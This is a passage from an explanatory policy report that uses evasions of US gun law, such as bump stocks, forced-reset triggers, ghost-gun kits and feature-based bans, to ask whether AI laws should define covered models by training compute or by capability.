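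No developer is publicly known to have shrunk, split or relabelled a training run to keep a model under a legal threshold. That is weak evidence that none has done so, because companies rarely publish their total training compute.

The chip industry has a clear case, however. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with that connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similar variant of the H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The US government tightened the rule in October 2023 to cover both chips.

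Nvidia redesigned its product because the limit determined whether it could sell in China at all. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, so developers have had little reason to do the same. If California adopts mandatory outside testing and emergency shutdown powers, and keeps a compute threshold to decide who is subject to them, developers will have far more reason to stay just below it.

### Too many models above the line

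A fixed threshold can also cover models that need little scrutiny. Epoch AI has projected that more than 200 models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2030, as chips improve and companies spend more on training. The projection may be somewhat high because it depends on outside estimates of training compute, and McCandlish says outsiders overestimated Anthropic's.

Whether 200 models would be too many depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose were to oversee the leading developers, most of those models would be irrelevant, because by 2030 a model trained with 10^26 FLOP may be far behind the best. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and a model can still help someone attack a power grid after a competitor builds a stronger one. If better algorithms continue to raise what developers can do with 10^26 FLOP, an ordinary model of 2030 could be more dangerous than the best of 2026, and 200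 such models might deserve at least some oversight.

Sacks objects to a 10^25 line because of who would have to pay for that oversight. Safety rules have fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb more easily than a small firm whose models are far from the frontier. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 would cost about $7 million. A university or a young start-up would rarely spend that much on one model, but a medium-sized company might, and the price falls as chips improve. Anthropic's recommendation is limited to large developers, so it would spare many of the firms Sacks has in mind, but it would not cover a small company with an unusually capable model.

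## Why did the bump stock escape the machine gun law?

A compute threshold defines an AI model by how it was made, and American gun law contains a much older definition of the same kind. Federal law identifies a machine gun by how its trigger works. A bump stock is a plastic accessory that lets an ordinary rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun without changing how the trigger works. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun.

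### The 1934 definition

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after gangsters had used machine guns to rob banks and murder rivals. Its definition of a machine gun, now in section 5845(b) of the tax code, covers any weapon that needs only "a single function of the trigger" to fire several shots "automatically", with no reloading by hand in between. Weapons designed to fire this way also count, as do weapons that someone could readily restore to do so. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to possess or transfer a machine gun, with limited exceptions.

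The drafters anticipated add-ons. Under the same section, a part designed to convert a weapon into a machine gun is itself a machine gun, even when it isn't installed. The Congressional Research Service's *Forced-Reset Triggers* gives the example of the "Glock switch", which makes a semiautomatic pistol fire repeatedly with a single function of the trigger. But a conversion part is illegal only if the gun it produces meets the main definition, so the part's legal status depends on how that definition describes the trigger.

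The definition contains no rate of fire. In *Cargill*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor collected these figures for the AR-15, a common semiautomatic rifle, and the M16, its military relative:

| Weapon and shooter | Rounds per minute |
|---|---|
| AR-15, ordinary shooter | about 60 |
| AR-15, professional sport shooter | up to 180 |
| AR-15 with a bump stock | 400 to 800 |
| M16 in automatic mode | 700 to 950 |

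### What the accessory changes

When a shooter pulls the trigger of a semiautomatic rifle, a spring-loaded hammer strikes the firing pin and fires one shot. The rifle then ejects the empty cartridge, loads a new one and swings the hammer back until a catch called the disconnector holds it. The rifle can't fire again while the shooter keeps the trigger back. When the shooter lets the trigger forward, the hammer slips off the disconnector and onto the trigger, ready for another pull.

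A fully automatic version of the rifle has one more part, the auto sear. It releases the hammer each time a new cartridge is in place, so the rifle keeps firing from a single pull for as long as the shooter holds the trigger back.

Shooters found a way to get a similar result from a semiautomatic by using its recoil. In "bump firing", the shooter holds the trigger finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. The recoil knocks the rifle back from the finger, which lets the trigger reset. The push then brings the rifle forward again, so the trigger hits the finger and another shot fires. People can do this with a finger hooked through a belt loop, but they have to hold the rifle at the hip and can't aim well.

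A bump stock makes the technique much easier. It replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the rifle slides back and forth, and it has a ledge to keep the finger still. The shooter can use the sights, and the casing controls the direction and distance of the recoil. The shooter still has to push forward with the other hand, and the trigger still moves back and forth for every shot.

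### ATF changes its mind

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that classifies such devices, reversed its position on bump stocks twice.

The earlier reversal concerned the Akins Accelerator, which had an internal spring that drove the rifle forward after each recoil. ATF approved it at first, then reclassified it as a machine gun in 2006, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 2009. Later bump stocks had no spring, so the shooter had to push the rifle forward by hand. On more than ten occasions, under several administrations, ATF concluded that a rifle with such a stock was not a machine gun. In April 2017 it reasoned that the shooter had to keep applying forward pressure and that each shot required a separate function of the trigger.

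One seller advertised the bump stock as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". The evasion was open, and the regulator agreed in writing that the machine gun law did not cover the device.

In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas, using rifles fitted with bump stocks, fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd within minutes, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress proposed bans within days, but none became law. In 2018 ATF instead issued a rule interpreting "single function of the trigger" as "a single pull of the trigger and analogous motions" and adding bump stocks by name to the regulatory definition of a machine gun. Owners who did not destroy their bump stocks or hand them in within 90 days could face prosecution.

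Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted bump stocks banned, warned that ATF had no authority to ban them and that only legislation would work. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. He lost at trial and before a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then won before the full court. A majority agreed that the law's definition of a machine gun was at least ambiguous, and that judges should resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the person it might send to prison. Eight judges went further and thought the definition clearly excluded bump stocks. Other appeals courts had split on the question, so the Supreme Court took the case.

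### Thomas: look at the trigger

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, used dictionaries to read "function of the trigger" as "the mode of action by which the trigger activates the firing mechanism". On an AR-15, that is the movement of a curved lever, which must release the hammer and reset before the rifle can fire again, with or without a bump stock. The bump stock shortens the time between functions of the trigger but doesn't combine them into one. Thomas compared using a bump stock to firing with a very fast finger, which doesn't turn a rifle into a machine gun either.

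ATF answered that the shooter pulls the trigger once, and everything after that follows from the recoil. Thomas made three replies.

- Congress did not distinguish between pulling the trigger and bumping it against a still finger. What matters is how many shots the rifle fires each time the shooter engages the trigger.
- ATF itself conceded that sliding the rifle forward was one of its "analogous motions". If the slide that starts the firing is a function of the trigger, then so is each slide that follows.
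- A shooter can bump fire a plain rifle with no accessory at all, also by holding one finger still and pushing with the other hand. On ATF's reasoning the plain rifle would be a machine gun, which ATF denied.

Thomas also held, on independent grounds, that even if a bump-stock rifle could fire several shots by a single function of the trigger, it would not do so "automatically", because the shooter must also keep up the right forward pressure. If the pressure is too strong, the trigger can't reset, and if it is too weak, the rifle won't fire. Firing several shots therefore takes a single function of the trigger "and then some". Holding down the trigger of an M16 is different, in his view, because that pressure is what makes the trigger function.

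Thomas's example was the Ithaca Model 37, a pump-action shotgun. If the user holds down the trigger and works the pump, the gun fires each time a new cartridge enters the chamber. ATF accepted that it fires several shots by one function of the trigger but said it doesn't do so automatically, because a hand works the pump. Thomas thought the same reasoning should apply to a rifle that a hand pushes forward, so it doesn't fire automatically either.

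The remaining objection was that this reading defeats the law's purpose. Under the presumption against ineffectiveness, courts avoid reading a statute in a way that lets offenders easily escape it. Thomas held that the presumption protects a law from becoming useless, and that this law was far from useless because it still covered every traditional machine gun. A legislature may write a law that covers less than its broadest purpose would suggest, and Thomas wrote that Congress could have defined machine guns by rate of fire but did not. He added that ATF was in a poor position to call the narrow reading unworkable after applying it for almost a decade.

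### Sotomayor: look at the shooter

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, used the same dictionary definitions as the majority but reached the opposite conclusion. She argued that a trigger's purpose is to set a mechanism going, so its "function" is what it enables a person to do. On her reading, one act by the shooter that starts a sequence of many shots is a single function, regardless of how the parts inside move. She also pointed out that the majority needed six diagrams and an animation to explain its reading of an ordinary phrase.

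Her best evidence came from 1934, when the president of the National Rifle Association proposed the words "function of the trigger" at a House hearing and used "a single pull of the trigger" and "a single function of the trigger" as equivalents. The House and Senate reports on the bill described a machine gun as firing more than one shot by "a single pull". The Supreme Court also used "single pull" in a 1994 case about the same definition. When a justice asked for evidence that people in 1934 understood "function of the trigger" to mean the gun's mechanics, Cargill's lawyer could not offer any.

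Sotomayor argued that a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock fires "automatically" because it does two jobs that a person with an old-fashioned gun had to do after each shot. The rifle reloads itself, and the bump stock takes over the repeated trigger pulls. The shooter has to keep up steady pressure, but an M16 also stops firing when the shooter lets go. The shooter doesn't need a separate trigger pull to begin, either. With a finger resting on the stock's finger ledge, the shooter can fire the first shot by pushing the rifle forward and keep it firing by continuing to push.

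She also answered Thomas's two comparisons. Bump firing without the accessory takes strength and skill, because the shooter must control the recoil, the finger's position and the rifle's return. The bump stock controls nearly all of that. The Model 37 shotgun requires manual reloading, which alone excludes it from the definition.

Sotomayor then listed other home-made devices that already counted as machine guns. In a 2003 appeals case, a man had put a motorised fishing reel inside a rifle's trigger guard. When he pulled a switch, the reel turned and worked the trigger repeatedly. In 2017, ATF also classified a glove with a moving piston as a machine gun. In both devices, the curved lever moved for every shot, just as it does with a bump stock. The usual explanation is that the switch had become the real trigger, so one function of the switch fired many shots. That is reasonable, but it means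 somebody must decide which part counts as the trigger before applying the mechanical test.

### Which reading is better?

Thomas's reading fits the words slightly better. The phrase is about a function of the trigger, and the trigger on these rifles does the same thing once for each shot. His point about bump firing by hand is also hard to answer. Sotomayor's distinction between a strong, skilled shooter and an ordinary one is a matter of degree, and Congress included no measure of skill in the law.

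The argument that a rifle with a bump stock doesn't fire "automatically" is weaker. Both that rifle and a machine gun need constant pressure from the shooter's hand, and it seems odd for a felony to depend on whether that pressure is forward or backward.

The history favours Sotomayor, and Thomas did not discuss the 1934 hearing, but it doesn't settle the case. On the guns Congress was considering, the finger's pull and the trigger's movement happened together, so nobody had to decide which one counted. The NRA's president said that a pistol shooter must release the trigger and pull it again to fire a second shot. With a bump stock, the shooter releases the trigger after each shot but doesn't pull it again.

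Neither side made speed the legal test. Sotomayor used rates of fire to show what Congress was worried about, but she too read the law to cover any weapon that keeps firing after one act by the shooter, even if it fires slowly.

Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but wrote separately that he doubted the result made sense as policy. He thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. The Las Vegas shooting, he wrote, had strengthened the case for amending the law but did not change its meaning. Alito suggested that Congress might have amended it already if ATF had kept to its earlier interpretation. That is plausible, because while the 2018 rule lasted, it gave legislators what they wanted without a vote.

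The decision left states free to ban bump stocks. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, estimated in *The Supreme Court Struck Down the Federal Ban on Bump Stocks* that the ruling could immediately affect up to 34 states.

### Forced-reset triggers

The next device, the forced-reset trigger, did not need the forward push. In an ordinary semiautomatic, a spring returns the trigger once the finger relaxes. With a forced-reset trigger, the rifle's moving parts drive the hammer back after each shot, and the hammer forces the trigger forward against the finger. A locking bar holds the trigger there until the next cartridge is safely in place. If the finger is still pressing, the trigger then moves back and the rifle fires again. Sotomayor wrote that it feels much like an M16 to the shooter.

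In 2021, ATF examined two versions, Rare Breed Triggers' FRT-15 and the similar Wide Open Trigger, and classified both as machine guns. In March 2022 it warned all licensed dealers that a device counts as a machine gun if it fires more than one shot "with a single, continuous pull of the trigger". Seizures continued until at least September 2023. According to NRA-ILA (2025), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, the agency also urged some owners to give up their triggers or risk prosecution.

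Two federal trial judges then disagreed. Nine months before *Cargill*, Judge Nina Morrison in New York found that the government would probably win its case against Rare Breed and barred the company from selling the devices. The Associated Press (2023) quoted her as writing that the company had put "tens of thousands of their customers at risk of criminal prosecution". In Texas, Judge Reed O'Connor waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Cargill* and ruled against ATF in July 2024 (*National Association for Gun Rights, Inc. v. Garland*, reproduced by FindLaw).

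Both sides in the Texas case agreed on how the device works, which nearly decided the matter for O'Connor. "Function" refers to what the trigger does, while "pull" refers to what a person does, and this trigger releases the hammer and resets for every shot. If a shooter forces it all the way back so that it can't reset, the gun malfunctions, whereas a machine gun keeps firing only while its trigger stays back.

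In a government video, a rifle kept firing while a zip tie held its trigger. O'Connor replied that the plastic must have stretched, letting the trigger reset and then pulling it back again like an added spring. He was probably right about the mechanics, but a rifle that keeps firing with only a zip tie on its trigger is "automatic" in the everyday sense.

O'Connor distinguished the Akins Accelerator in a similar way. Its spring helped fire the next shot, while a forced-reset trigger only helps reset the trigger, which the shooter's finger must then press again. The government also argued that the device fires about as fast as a machine gun and has no disconnector. O'Connor answered that the definition mentions neither feature and that Congress could add them. He struck down the classification nationwide, not only for the plaintiffs.

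Forced-reset triggers are a harder case than bump stocks, as Cargill's lawyer conceded to the Supreme Court. Thomas's second ground depended on the work a shooter's other hand does when firing with a bump stock. With a forced-reset trigger, the shooter only has to keep pressing the trigger, as with an M16. O'Connor's ruling therefore rests almost entirely on the meaning of "function".

### Settlement and state bans

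No appeals court has ruled on that reasoning in either case. The Fifth Circuit heard the government's appeal in December 2024. Before it ruled, the Department of Justice (2025), by then under President Trump, settled its disputes with Rare Breed and its allies in Texas, New York and Utah. The court dismissed the appeal three days after the settlement was announced, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Case on Biden Gun Rule Ends as Trump DOJ Settles* (2025).

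Under the settlement, the government returns triggers that it seized or that owners surrendered, unless it needs them as evidence or they are subject to forfeiture. ATF lists the FRT-15 and the Wide Open Trigger as covered and has agreed not to enforce the machine gun ban against them. Rare Breed promised not to design such triggers for pistols and to enforce its patents against infringing products that could threaten public safety. It has been suing rivals since. Bloomberg Law's *Trigger Device Maker Sues Rival Over Patents Following DOJ Deal* (2026) describes one such case, filed in Wyoming over four patents. In place of the ban, the federal government now relies partly on one manufacturer's commercial interest in keeping out competitors.

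Fourteen states and Washington, DC, sued in June 2025 to keep the returned triggers out. ATF agreed not to send any to those jurisdictions, and the states dropped the case in April 2026. The devices remain illegal under California law whatever the federal government does, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Protections Against Forced Reset Trigger Returns in California* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A California owner can transfer a seized trigger to a state that allows it or surrender it permanently.

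The federal ban on machine guns is itself under some pressure. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit's judges voted 10 to 7 against rehearing a challenge to it, but two of the ten were willing to consider its constitutionality in a later case. Together with the seven, they would form a majority (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Signals Interest in Challenge to Machine-Gun Ban*, 2026). In October the Justice Department also said it would stop broadly enforcing the 1934 Act's registration requirements for silencers and short-barreled rifles (Williams, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*, 2026). Alito invited Congress to amend the definition of a machine gun, but it has not done so.

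### The word Congress chose

The machine gun law already covered conversion parts, and it still works well against a Glock switch or an auto sear, which produce the mechanism Congress described. It failed against accessories like bump stocks, which produced the same effect by another mechanism, so a better clause on accessories would not have saved the ban.

Congress could have written the law in terms of rate of fire. It was willing to use measurements, since the same section, as printed by GovInfo, sets a minimum barrel length of 16 inches for an ordinary rifle. One of the Senate bills introduced after the Las Vegas shooting would have banned devices designed "to accelerate the rate of fire of a semiautomatic rifle", and some states have adopted rate-of-fire rules. Similar wording in the federal law would have covered bump stocks and forced-reset triggers without anyone having to examine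 the trigger mechanism.

The drafters of the 1934 law may have thought their wording was broad. Some machine guns of the time fired at the push of a thumb, and Cargill's lawyer agreed in court that Congress wrote "function" instead of "pull" to include them. Ninety years later, six justices read "function" as the movement of the trigger, so the law now covers only guns that fire more than one shot each time the trigger moves.

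## How have gun laws reached kits, parts and lists of features?

The bump stock fell outside the machine gun ban because the 1934 definition depends on what the trigger does. Other gun laws cover objects that are not yet guns, parts sold on their own, guns with certain combinations of features, or any device that makes a gun fire faster. Courts have upheld some of these laws, and manufacturers have designed products to avoid others.

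### Kits that are almost guns

Under US federal law, companies that make or sell firearms must have a federal licence, keep sales records, run background checks and put serial numbers on their products. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also treats the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm by itself.

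Making a gun at home took expensive equipment in 1968. 3D printing and reinforced plastics later let companies sell kits that buyers finished themselves. Some sellers argued that a kit was not a firearm and sold it without a background check or serial number. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treated a kit as a firearm if the buyer could readily complete it. To decide what "readily" means, the agency considers the time, skill and equipment required and whether any missing parts are easy to get.

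Judge Reed O'Connor threw out ATF's rule in 2023. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the Act covers no kits, however complete. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

In the majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a Glock-style pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

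The Act covers only a "weapon" that someone can convert, so Gorsuch had to show that the kit was a weapon before anyone assembled it. He observed that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one if its purpose is clear. Someone who buys a flat-packed table from IKEA calls it a table, and a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. The Act also expressly includes starter guns, which fire blanks at races and need work before they can fire a bullet.

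Gorsuch also used the starter gun to gauge what "readily" means. A person with no special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. The Polymer80 kit takes no more time or skill to assemble, so it qualifies too. He reasoned similarly about an unfinished frame that Polymer80 sold, which needed only some plastic tabs removed and a few holes drilled.

The ruling is narrow because the challengers had argued that ATF could not regulate any kit or any unfinished frame, so the government only had to show that the Act covers some of them. Gorsuch compared the harder cases to the puzzle of how many grains you can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. At some point a kit lacks so many parts, or needs so much work, that it is no longer a weapon, but the majority did not say where that point is. ATF conceded that the Act does not cover a trigger, barrel,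 stock or magazine sold separately. The majority also left open whether the agency may consider the tools, templates and instructions that come with an unfinished frame.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried that honest sellers might not know whether their products were covered. He was reassured that most of the penalties apply only to people who know they are breaking the law, but the penalties for skipping a background check do not require that knowledge. Justice Sotomayor answered that a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product before selling it.

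Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. Thomas thought a kit was not a weapon until someone had built it, because nobody can fight with it before then. A 1938 law had covered any part of a firearm, but Congress replaced it in 1968 with a narrower one that singles out frames and receivers. His best argument was that the words about ready conversion appear in the Act's clause on weapons but not in its clause on frames, a difference ATF itself had stressed in a 2021 court filing.

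Thomas also warned against treating an object as whatever someone can easily turn it into. An owner can convert an AR-15 into a machine gun with a cheap piece of metal, even a coat hanger, so by that reasoning every AR-15 might already count as a machine gun. Gorsuch replied that the machine gun law is a separate statute with different wording. Alito agreed that the rule was valid for a nearly complete kit or frame, but objected that the majority had upheld the whole rule under a lenient test that the parties had never properly argued over.

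Four of the six justices who had ruled against ATF on bump stocks nine months earlier ruled for it here. The most likely explanation is that Congress wrote explicitly in 1968 about what an object could become, so the majority could apply the law to a new product without stretching an old description of a mechanism. A comparable AI rule would cover a model below the compute threshold if someone could easily extend it into a dangerous one. Such a rule might also cover nearly every capable model, the kind of overreach Thomas feared for the AR-15.

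### Parts made for conversion

The machine gun law regulates conversion parts directly, but it covers a single part only if its maker designed and intended it "solely and exclusively" for conversion. A combination of parts need only be designed and intended for conversion. The stricter test for single parts protects sellers of springs, pins and other components with ordinary uses. ATF has applied this rule to drop-in auto sears for the AR-15 since 1981.

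The ban on Glock switches has been hard to enforce. The devices are about the size of a Lego piece (Governor Lamont's office, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Pistols*, 2026). The number of converted pistols recovered in crimes rose by 784% between 2019 and 2023, according to federal figures cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026). A modified automatic weapon was involved in a 2022 shooting near the California Capitol that killed six people and wounded a dozen (Assemblymember Gabriel's office, 2026).

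California therefore restricted sales of the pistol that accepts the part. Its law AB 1127, in force since 1 July 2026, forbids licensed dealers from selling a "machinegun-convertible pistol". En Bloc Press' *Sunsets and Switches* quotes the definition, which has two main conditions. The pistol must have a cruciform trigger bar, a cross-shaped part found in Glocks and their imitators, and a person must be able to convert it readily "by hand or with common household tools". A Glock switch pushes this bar out of the position where it would stop the pistol after one shot.

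Both conditions have to hold. An equally convertible pistol with a different trigger bar is legal under this definition, and so is one with a cruciform bar that resists conversion. California wants manufacturers to make their pistols harder to convert. State officials describe the law as an instruction to redesign pistols, not a ban on Glocks, and the bill, *AB 1127*, makes special provision for older approved pistols whose makers change only the features that made them convertible. NRA-ILA reports that Glock announced design changes soon after the law passed but denied that the law was the reason.

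AB 1127 also uses civil lawsuits to put pressure on the firearms industry. California already required gun companies to have "reasonable controls" against misuse of their products. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), the bill adds measures to prevent people from installing and using pistol converters. A company may therefore have to consider what customers will attach to its guns after the sale.

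The Justice Department (2026) sued on the day the sales ban took effect, arguing that it violates the Second Amendment. Eight days later, Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to suspend the ban. She wrote that the constitutional claim might have merit, but the department had sued under a statute about patterns of misconduct by law enforcement, and she doubted that the statute applied (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). She also noted that Californians could still own these pistols, buy them from private sellers through a dealer, or buy ones that dealers had received before 2026. The Firearms Policy Coalition and other gun-rights groups then asked for an injunction in a separate case.

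New York, Connecticut and Maryland have passed similar laws. A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). Maryland's law is broader than California's because it also covers manufacturing and buying (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *NRA, Firearms Advocates Sue Maryland Over State's Glock Ban*). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a court has so far left it in place (CBS News, *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*).

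These lawsuits are mostly about the right to own a popular handgun, so they are weak evidence of whether the definition works. The federal ban on conversion parts avoids that dispute because hardly anyone has a lawful use for a Glock switch. The AI equivalent would be a rule covering anyone who publishes an adapter (a file of weights) designed to give an open model a dangerous ability. The rule would apply even if no user had combined the adapter with the model.

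### The two-feature test

From September 1994 to September 2004, federal law banned the manufacture and sale of new "semiautomatic assault weapons". There was no accepted technical definition of an assault weapon, so Congress combined a list of named guns, including the Colt AR-15 and the TEC-9 pistol, with a test for guns it had not named. A semiautomatic rifle was illegal if it accepted a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

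- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that protrudes conspicuously beneath the action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel designed to take one
- a grenade launcher

The law had separate lists of features for pistols and shotguns. It also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. Guns and magazines made before the ban remained legal to own and sell.

A dealer could easily apply the test by looking at a rifle and counting its features, and a manufacturer could just as easily design around it. A company could keep an AR-15's detachable magazine and pistol grip if it left off the bayonet mount, flash suppressor and telescoping stock. The resulting rifle fired the same ammunition at the same speed. Bushmaster sold such a rifle, the XM-15, and the Washington snipers used one in 2002. Intratec replaced its TEC-9 with a pistol that lacked the threaded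 barrel and named it the AB-10, for "after ban".

In 2004, the criminologist Christopher Koper and two colleagues wrote the main evaluation of the ban for the Justice Department's research arm. Most earlier studies had found that assault weapons were used in about 2% of gun crimes, and no study had put the share above 8%. In the six cities the team examined, assault weapons' share of crime guns fell by between 17% and 72% after the ban. Most of the decline was in assault pistols. The evidence on rifles was less clear, partly because the new legal models were similar to the banned ones.

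Large magazines mattered more because criminals also used them in many ordinary pistols, but tens of millions of old magazines remained on the market. Koper's team could not credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence. They expected that if Congress renewed the ban, its effects would be small at best and perhaps too small to measure.

In a more favourable 2019 study, Charles DiMaggio and colleagues looked at 44 mass shootings between 1981 and 2017 and found that deaths in such shootings were 70% less likely during the ban. But 44 shootings is a small sample, and other things changed over those decades. The study also can't separate the effect of the feature test from that of the magazine limit, which is the more plausible cause of any reduction in deaths.

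Several states have kept feature tests and tightened them. California, New York and Connecticut ban a semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine if it has even one listed feature. Manufacturers responded by making "featureless" rifles, some with an awkward fin in place of the pistol grip.

California's rules treated a magazine as fixed rather than detachable if the user needed a tool to remove it, and they counted a bullet as a tool. Companies therefore recessed the release button so that a shooter could press it with the tip of a bullet. This "bullet button" allowed fairly quick reloading on a rifle that legally had a fixed magazine. In 2016 the legislature changed the definition so that a magazine is fixed only if removing it requires taking the gun's action apart.

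These laws have fared better in court than in the market. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block Connecticut's ban, reasoning that it restricts unusually dangerous weapons and leaves many legal alternatives. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear an Illinois case that could overturn such bans, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

The 1994 list failed mainly because it included the wrong features. A bayonet mount adds almost nothing to the harm a rifle can do, so a manufacturer could remove it without making the rifle less useful to the buyer. A feature that the weapon needs, such as a large magazine, would be harder to remove. A similar list for AI models might include the number of parameters, the kinds of input a model accepts and its access to tools. Such a list would encourage developers to drop whichever features mattered least.

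### Any device that speeds up fire

Some states define a banned accessory by its effect on the gun. California has long banned "multiburst trigger activators", which include any manual or powered trigger device designed to increase a semiautomatic's rate of fire. After the Las Vegas shooting, Maryland banned "rapid fire trigger activators", defined as devices that make the trigger work faster or the gun fire faster once attached. Florida passed a ban in 2018, after the Parkland school shooting.

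These laws don't depend on a single "function of the trigger", so forced-reset triggers stayed illegal in Maryland after the federal government stopped treating them as machine guns in 2025. *Attorney General Brown Blocks the Return and Sales of Machine Gun Conversion*, from the Maryland Attorney General's office, describes them as devices that "dramatically increase a firearm's rate of fire", a phrase close to the wording of the state's ban.

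Setting the baseline is difficult because many harmless changes, such as a lighter trigger or a more comfortable grip, let someone shoot a little faster. Maryland's legislators saw this problem and exempted replacement triggers that merely improve on the original, but someone still has to decide when an improvement becomes a rapid-fire device.

Florida bans accessories that mimic automatic fire or make a gun fire faster than a person could without help. A professional can fire an AR-15 about three times as fast as an ordinary shooter, so the result could depend on which of them a court uses for comparison. A gun with a bump stock fires faster than either, so bump stocks are illegal in both cases. A fixed legal limit, such as 300 rounds a minute, would remove most of this uncertainty, but it would need a standard test with a specified gun and shooter.

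Few courts have ruled on these definitions. In 2020 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a suit by Maryland owners who argued that the ban was too vague and took their property without compensation. In 2025 a Minnesota trial judge struck down a ban on binary triggers, which fire once on the pull and once on the release, on grounds that did not involve the definition. The legislature had put the ban into an enormous bill on unrelated subjects, which the state constitution forbids.

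The record is therefore encouraging but limited. These laws have covered new devices without amendment, and their worst problems come from small increases in firing speed, which prosecutors have little reason to pursue. A comparable AI threshold would be based on tested capability, and it would also need a fixed score and a standard test procedure.

### A warning from the pistol brace

ATF's rule on pistol braces used a different test of use and failed badly. Federal law requires owners to register a rifle with a barrel shorter than 16 inches, and possessing an unregistered one can bring up to ten years in prison. A pistol with a barrel that short needs no registration. The law distinguishes the two by whether the maker designed and intended the gun to be fired from the shoulder.

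A stabilizing brace blurs that difference. It fits on the back of a heavy pistol and straps to the forearm. Its inventor designed it to help a disabled veteran shoot with one hand, but many braces also work well against the shoulder. ATF approved a number of them from 2012 onward and later estimated that Americans owned about 3 million.

In 2021 ATF proposed a worksheet for classifying pistols fitted with stabilizing braces. An examiner would award points for features, and a gun that scored four points in either of two sections would count as a short-barrelled rifle. Gun owners objected in large numbers, and ATF dropped the worksheet. Under the final rule of January 2023, ATF would instead check whether the back of the gun had enough surface area for firing from the shoulder. If it did, ATF would consider six other factors, including the gun's weight and length, its sights, the manufacturer's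 advertising and how people were likely to use it.

ATF gave no weights for these factors and set no minimum surface area. The last factor was especially awkward because a manufacturer could design and sell a brace for the forearm, and guns fitted with it could still be classed as rifles if customers posted videos of themselves shooting from the shoulder. Owners had until the end of May 2023 to register their guns, remove the braces or give the guns up.

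The Fifth Circuit found in August 2023 that the rule was probably unlawful because ATF had never given the public a chance to comment on the test it finally adopted. The judges also thought an ordinary citizen could hardly tell which guns the rule covered. In June 2024 O'Connor struck the rule down nationwide, holding that it was arbitrary and procedurally defective. The Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, reached a similar conclusion that August. It criticised ATF for publishing pictures of dozens of guns it classed as rifles without explaining how the factors led to that classification.

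ATF's test for kits also weighs several factors without a formula, yet it survived. Congress had written "readily" into the Gun Control Act, and the justices could compare a kit with the starter gun. The challengers had also attacked the whole rule, so one clear example of a kit covered by the Act was enough to uphold the rule. For braces, the statute required ATF to consider what the gun's maker intended, and the agency turned that into an open-ended inquiry with prison as a possible penalty.

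The rejected worksheet might have done better in court, because a manufacturer could at least have added up the points before selling a gun. But a company could also have redesigned its product to score three, just under the limit, and the 1994 ban had the same weakness.

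## Should a law define a thing by its build or by its effect?

The federal machine gun ban uses a structural definition, which describes a mechanism, while Maryland's ban on rapid-fire devices uses a functional one, which describes a result. An AI law can likewise define the models it covers by the number of operations used to train them or by what they can do.

The main argument for defining a thing by its build is that people can tell in advance whether a law covers them. A company can add up the computing operations it plans to use in training, and a gun owner can measure a barrel. Enforcement is easy because an inspector can repeat the measurement. An official who dislikes a company also has little room to treat it worse than its competitors.

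The argument for defining a thing by its effect is that legislatures rarely care about triggers or arithmetic for their own sake. A law that names the dangerous result covers new ways of producing it as soon as somebody invents them. A manufacturer can escape the law only by making the product less dangerous, which is what the legislature wanted.

### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the effort required by each option in a closely related choice. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers settle the content before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", they leave most of the content for a court to settle afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the right speed for the road. Standards take more effort to use, because each driver has to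 guess what a court would think and each court has to work out the answer again.

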